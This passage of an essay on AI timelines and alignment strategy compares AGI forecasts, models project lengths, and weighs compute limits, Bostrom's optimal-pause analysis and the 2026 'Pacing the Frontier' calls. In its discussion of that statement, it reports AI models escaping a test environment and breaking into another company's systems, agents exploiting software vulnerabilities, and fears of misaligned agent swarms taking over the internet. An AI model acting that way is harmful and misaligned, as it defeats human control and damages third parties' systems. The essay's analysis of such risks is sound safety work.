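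People can focus on early dates and still try to postpone them. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. Greenblatt co-wrote the plan with five others. If it succeeded, a project begun in 2026 would have about 14 years to pay off, and many of the slow projects that Ord defends would finish comfortably in time.

### Current forecasts and what they measure

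Forecasts of AGI can be decades apart partly because they concern different events. One of the latest is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Another well-known source is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question that anyone can answer. Its median below comes from a copy Longterm Wiki made in February 2026.

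| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Median mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | Same | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | August 2026 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 | 2026 |
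| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
| Metaculus, copied by Longterm Wiki | One system passes a hard Turing test, assembles a complex model car, and does well on set tests of knowledge and coding | Median April 2033 | February 2026 |
| Ord | AI could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 | March 2026 |
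| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agree that AI beats 90% of professionals at nearly all desk work, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | April–May 2026 |

An AI company could automate its coding several years before any robot assembles the model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicts when its members will agree that AGI exists, which could be well after it does. If Yudkowsky is right that agreement comes last, the panel's dates are a poor guide to the final years. Its medians also leave out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that included, the experts' figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

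The AI Futures forecasts, by contrast, assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they make no allowance for government restrictions. Ord considers it a common mistake about AGI dates to confuse what could happen with what will happen. When a reader objected that his milestone was vague, he replied that planners need to know when alignment has to be solved, and that a precise substitute would only require a second forecast linking it to that deadline. A forecast with no definition is worse. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that nobody can properly score the "AGI 2027" prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by an investor, because the report doesn't define AGI.

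Recent track records favour people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In one small example, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. But Ord keeps a late median because predicting the next year's test results is different from knowing how many more abilities an AI needs.

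Forecasts also move in both directions. The Metaculus median was once April 2030, with the middle half of forecasts running from 2026 to 2038, but Longterm Wiki's copy shows a median of April 2033 by February 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that by January 2026 Kokotajlo had pushed his dates back. Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A funder who planned to start the final push once that median was less than three years away would have waited in January and started in April.

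### A three-year and an eight-year project

How much these differences matter depends on the length of the project. Suppose someone in March 2026 could start a project that takes three years or one that takes eight, and each is worthless if the end point comes first. Ord gives a 10% chance of arrival within 3 years, 20% within 5 and 50% within about 12. Kokotajlo's figures come from his probabilities for presidential terms. The table interpolates linearly between the dates in each forecast.

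| | Ord | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the three-year project finishes in time | 90% | 71% |
| Chance that the eight-year project finishes in time | 67% | 33% |
| How many times more valuable the eight-year project must be to match one three-year project | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| The same, against two three-year projects in a row | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| The same, if work counts five times as much when the end point comes within eight years | 4.3 | 9.3 |

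Ord's book example resembles the first two rows because it includes only the risk of finishing too late. By that measure, the eight-year project keeps a third of its value even with Kokotajlo's dates. But someone who chooses it also gives up the shorter projects they could have done in the meantime, so it has to be worth more to justify the choice.

The last row adds Greenblatt's claim about leverage, using an invented factor of five. With Kokotajlo's dates, the slow project must then be about nine times as valuable as one fast project. Ord thinks some projects are 10 or 100 times better than the alternatives, and these would qualify. A project that is only several times better might qualify with Ord's dates, but not with Kokotajlo's. Changing from Ord's dates to Kokotajlo's roughly doubles the required multiple in the last row, about as much as adding the leverage factor does with Ord's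 dates. Greenblatt and Ord could therefore agree on a date and still give different advice.

This comparison is for one person choosing one project. A group has a reason to split its effort between fast and slow projects, because each additional person adds less as one kind gets crowded. Without crowding, a group maximizing expected value would put everyone on whichever kind came out ahead, even if it was uncertain about the date. If slow projects are worth half as much as fast ones in expectation, and a returns exponent of 0.3 applies separately to each kind, the best split gives slow projects about 27% of the effort. If they are worth a tenth as much, their share falls to about 4%. Most people would work on fast projects in both cases, as Greenblatt recommends, but a field of several hundred people would still have some working on projects that take eight years.

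## Pauses, warnings and early investment: what each adds

Besides fitting their projects to a forecast, people can try to delay the end point, as Greenblatt and his co-authors propose, bring the trigger forward, or put more work into the years before it. The table uses the step formula to compare these actions in the running example, which starts with 150 units of effort and, at a returns exponent of 0.3, about 24 units of progress.

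| Change to the running example | Effort | Progress at η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger one year earlier | +44 | +2.1 |
| End point one year later | +45 | +3.1 |
| Trigger and end point both one year later | +1 | +1 |
| Trigger one year later, end point unchanged | −44 | −2.1 |
| Effort doubled in each of the first 15 years | +15 | +3.5 |

An earlier trigger and a later end point add almost the same amount of effort, and each adds about three times as much as doubling the early work. But doubling the early work adds the most progress. A year with 45 units of effort produces only 3.1 times as much progress as a year with 1 unit, because the extra people crowd each other. Doubling adds 1 unit of effort to each of 15 uncrowded years, and each year gains 0.23 units of progress.

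This order holds only when the exponent η is low. A later end point overtakes doubling when η is above about 0.44, and an earlier trigger overtakes it above about 0.54. Both thresholds lie inside Cook's 90% interval for the exponent. The gain of 3.5 also requires doubling the effort from the start. Doubling it from year 12, when only three years remain before the trigger, adds 0.7.

Delaying both the trigger and the end point by a year adds almost no effort, but it adds about a third as much progress as delaying the end point alone. Unlike an earlier trigger, it also gives researchers another year for steps that they must take in order. Soares's 25-year chains of such steps would fit into the running example only if the end point came seven years later, no matter how early the newcomers arrived.

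If late progress is worth ten times as much as early progress, which is roughly Ord's factor, an extra year just before the end point is worth about 31 units. This weighting adds much less to the value of an earlier trigger, because recruiting people sooner doesn't make the systems they would learn from arrive sooner, and the newcomers would spend their extra year more than three years before the end point.

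### Limits on computing power

According to the Alignment Forum argument, limits on computing power do more harm than good if chips and algorithms keep improving. Such limits might delay the trigger but not the end point, which in the running example would mean a loss of 44 units for each year of delay. If the limits held for many years, whoever broke them first would also make a sudden jump in capability.

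Suppose chips deliver twice as much computation per dollar every two years, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every year. After four years under a fixed limit, a developer who broke it with the same budget would have the equivalent of 64 times as much computing power as at the start. The author makes an exception for limits that somehow cover hardware and software too, since building transformative AI would then stay about as hard.

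The stored-up jump also helps explain how the trigger could move without the end point. Accidents and AI's economic weight both depend on the technology's progress, so a limit that delays them should also delay the end point, unless developers later make up the lost ground. How much they would have to make up for the limit to do harm depends on the measure. If a limit delays the trigger by a year, total effort falls unless the end point is delayed by at least 0.98 years. Total progress, at an exponent of 0.3, falls only if the end point is delayed by less than about eight months.

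In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that chip export restrictions and taxes on data centres "would likely retard AI progress on the margin", though he doesn't estimate by how much. He also shares the worry that a pause could end in a stored-up jump in AI capabilities, with no chance for people to get used to weaker systems first. In an extreme case, the pause would last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control them.

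Limits might also bring the trigger forward by drawing attention to the danger. Bostrom suggests that calls for a pause could increase funding for safety research as a more acceptable alternative, even if no pause follows. But he can also imagine AI companies uniting against the campaign and marginalising safety researchers. And if the calls fail and no catastrophe occurs, people may stop listening to those who made them.

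The funding record gives some support to the argument against limits, because a limit that held down AI companies' revenue could have delayed the growth in alignment funding in 2026. The argument is weaker against limits imposed after donors have the money and researchers have capable systems to study.

### Showing failures early

A survey of machine-learning researchers, proposed on the Alignment Forum, could help get them to switch to alignment earlier. If many of them said that partial deception would make them switch, researchers could put resources into demonstrating it sooner.

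The discussion under the post produced two more questions for such a survey. One is which capabilities the researchers would have named in 2012. Their answers might show whether people act when AI reaches their threshold or replace it with a harder one. The other is how long they expect between the capability they name and a catastrophe. Someone who needs several years of training but switches two years before the catastrophe would be too late to do much.

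Suppose the field in the running example spends a whole early year on demonstrations that teach it nothing else. Measured by effort, this is worthwhile if it has a better than 1 in 44 chance of bringing the trigger forward by a year. Measured by progress, the chance has to be at least 47%, because the field gives up 1 unit for a chance of gaining 2.1. The field gives up less if the demonstrations also improve people's understanding of models, as much of the research on deception does.

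The public statements of 2026 are a rough substitute for the survey. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support work on ways to control the speed of AI development. According to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), the statement appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The statement gives the prospect of automated AI research as the reason for concern and doesn't mention that incident.

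Some signatories added their own reasons. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher, pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited vulnerabilities in real software. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote that AI's growing role in building its successors and the July attack on Hugging Face had changed his mind about slowing down. He worried that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

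These people responded to measured capabilities and a real accident more than to staged demonstrations of deception. But signing a statement takes a few minutes, while changing research fields can take years. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement's wording helped it win support. People could sign without agreeing that intervention was already necessary or endorsing a particular view of the risks. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many researchers would switch to alignment.

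Models' capabilities also limit how early a demonstration can come. Amodei says the models of 2023 weren't capable of significant deception, manipulation or cyberattacks. If so, researchers could build artificial examples but couldn't have shown sceptics a deployed model seriously deceiving its users.

### Moving quickly and pausing late

Bostrom mainly asks when people should launch superintelligence, given that research can make it safer but waiting also does harm. He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing.

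In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch of superintelligence succeeds, everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately gives an average of (1 − x)·1,400 years, which exceeds 40 as long as x is below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the assumed lifespan, and would drop to 33% if success added only 20 years to people's lives.

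The next version allows safety research to reduce the risk while people wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and λ the rate at which research reduces the risk. From these assumptions, life expectancy is greatest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, λ is about 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If research instead halves the risk every year, the wait from 50% is 3.9 years. Very slow research can also favour an early launch, because people would die during the wait while the risk barely fell.

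*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also has a more detailed version, which separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause afterwards. Before AGI, researchers lack the system that matters most, and the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". He assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next 12 months, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and then 2% a year.

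On those figures, the first 3.6 months remove 30% of the risk and the first 1.3 years remove nearly half, so the best pause is often short. The table shows the case in which AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year both before AGI arrives and during the five-year stretch of the pause.

| Risk at the start | Best pause after AGI is ready |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 9.4 months |
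| 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years |

Bostrom also asks what people should do if they could shorten the wait for AGI. He summarises the general strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same case, with a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best choice is to skip the five-year wait entirely and then pause for 1.3 years. At 80%, it is better to keep the wait.

Testing can make the pause longer. In Bostrom's five-year case, if developers start out unsure of the risk and learn about it from tests, the average pause rises from 1.3 to 3.2 years, and the average risk at launch falls from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some of his other cases, tests shorten the pause because they reassure developers sooner. Bostrom notes that much of the tests' value depends on whether developers are willing to change their plans in response.

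The short pauses depend on the windfall, and Bostrom assumes its size. Proportionally, the risk falls about 23 times as fast in the first 3.6 months as at a rate of 5% a year. In the running example, a late year produces 3.1 times as much progress as an early one, or 31 times if late progress counts tenfold. Bostrom's assumption is therefore close to the view that late work is far more valuable.

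The windfall is also the same size whether researchers had 20 years to prepare or none. If Soares is right that the necessary concepts take decades to develop, a field that skipped its early years and relied on its first months with AGI to make up for them would get much less from those months. The same is true in the multiplicative model, where results depend on human understanding as well as AI labour.

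Soares had already argued against a similar strategy in an imagined conversation with an AI capabilities researcher. The researcher wants to advance AI now, so that alignment researchers have an artificial mind to study, and intends to pause just before AI becomes dangerous. Soares replies that by then too little time would remain for the alignment work that has to be done in sequence.

A commenter on Soares's post thought the key variable was the time between understanding the basic shape of what will lead to AGI and reaching strong superintelligence. The commenter guessed that each doubling of that time might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the future's value, so stretching it from six months to two years would be worth 1% to 2%. The commenter suggested that keeping actual systems close to the limit of what is technically possible could help. That is also a reason to worry about letting a gap build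 up between the two, since capabilities could then jump suddenly.

Others questioned whether this would lengthen the interval between understanding what superintelligence is made of and building it. One asked why safety-minded researchers who advance AI would bring forward the understanding more than the superintelligence. Another expected that developers would probably build superintelligence before they understood what it was made of, which would leave no period of pausing with a well-understood system.

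### Counting only people who are alive now

The strongest criticism of Bostrom's paper was aimed at its premise that only existing people count. One critic argued that this premise practically decides the answer, because it would justify gambling almost everything on the current generation's chance of a much longer life. The critic also objected that Bostrom states some conclusions without repeating the premise, such as his comparison of superintelligence to surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

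The critic added that existing people care about what happens after their deaths. Governments plan for the climate many decades ahead and set rules for storing nuclear waste for centuries. Almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if people now alive went on to lead happy lives. Another commenter suggested a person-affecting view that gives weight to such wishes. On that view, if many people want humanity to survive, extinction would harm them in a way that Bostrom's calculation of years and quality of life leaves out.

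Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their current populations than on future ones. He thought their behaviour fit the goal of benefiting existing citizens better than the goal of impartially benefiting everyone who might ever live. He had taken the impartial view in several earlier papers and saw value in working out what follows from different moral positions. He had also said in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that its conclusions were incomplete because he was leaving the impartial analysis for later work.

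The best length for a pause depends heavily on the premise. If the only aim is instead for humanity to survive, and some other catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of ending it each year, waiting is worthwhile until another year of safety research would raise the chance of a successful launch by less than 0.1% of its current value. In a version of Bostrom's model where AGI is ready now and the risk is 20%, he gets a best pause of 1.3 years, while aiming only for survival gives about 33 years. The 0.1% figure is invented, but someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future could accept Bostrom's windfall and still want a pause lasting decades.

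### Whether a late pause is possible

A late pause adds more progress than an early one, but only if someone can arrange it. In the running example, a one-year late pause adds 3.1 units of progress, while an early delay, which pushes back both dates, adds 1. So an early delay that is certain to happen is better than a late pause with less than a 32% chance of happening. If late progress counts ten times as much, the late pause needs only about a 3% chance to be the better choice.

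In the simplest kind of late pause, the leading company would pause until a competitor caught up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it requires no new authority and ends on its own. But he thinks any lead is only a few months long, which might be enough for the first 3.6 months of his windfall but not for a pause of 1.3 years. A pause longer than the lead would need competitors to agree or governments to intervene.

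Governments could impose a moratorium individually or by agreement. Bostrom worries that a moratorium might push research into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. He considers a limited agreement more promising. If American and Chinese projects were at a similar stage, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

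Reactions to the idea of slowing down in 2026 suggest how hard this might be. President Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as the newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The two countries later agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than inspecting each other's data centres.

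If Byrnes is right that delay becomes harder once more actors think they can win by sprinting, that is a reason to slow down earlier. But Bostrom warns that an early pause can make a later one harder, because people may decide the first was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. Preparing for a pause without starting one avoids part of this problem. Preparation would include working out how to verify what developers are doing and deciding who has the authority to stop them.

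### What the 2026 calls want time for

*Pacing the Frontier* calls for an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Its signatories say these tools don't exist yet, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked only for the ability to slow AI development, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* makes clear, although CNN's report presented the statement as a call to slow it.

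They also disagreed about what that ability should look like. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred planning ahead to panicking in a crisis.

The statement says society may need to buy time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but it doesn't specifically mention alignment research. Gold quotes a podcast interview from that month in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a broader reason. He wanted time "for society to harden around these new capability levels". Stronger computer security and better preparation could reduce the damage from misaligned AI, but they would add little to the alignment curve.

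Amodei thinks slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave developers "an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability. He saw little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because he couldn't see what researchers would do with the time. Studying the alignment of 2023's models, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But researchers can learn from plenty of failures in current models.

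This reasoning resembles Bostrom's, although Amodei wants to slow down before AGI is ready. In the running example, an extra year or two after the trigger adds 45 to 90 units of effort, or 3.1 to 6.3 units of progress. A one-year delay before the trigger adds only 1 unit of effort and 1 unit of progress. Which figure applies to 2026 depends on whether the surge has begun. Funding has grown abruptly, but the number of researchers probably has not, so a year gained now might add much less work than an extra year after the trigger does in the example.

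Not all of the time would go to alignment research either. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists Amodei's other uses, including "operational excellence", interpretability, and testing and evaluating models. He also wants more time for public debate about how people should use AI. Running systems carefully might have prevented some of the summer's incidents, but it doesn't provide the new concepts that Soares thinks are missing.

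Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. He doesn't want companies to stop training models. A slowdown gains time more gradually than a pause. If developers improved their models at half the usual speed, they would gain one extra year every two years. The gain would be smaller if hardware kept improving and developers later used it to catch up.

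In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons included the risk that authoritarian states would build it first, AI's benefits, and his belief that companies can build it safely. But he went further than before in asking for laws, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following his proposals voluntarily, including starting to work with embedded evaluators.

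Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's position assumes careful engineering and moderate caution are enough to make the risks acceptable. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He also points out that Anthropic stays near the front to influence its rivals, which encourages them to race. If the racing brings the end point closer by as much as the slowdown delays it, alignment researchers gain no time.
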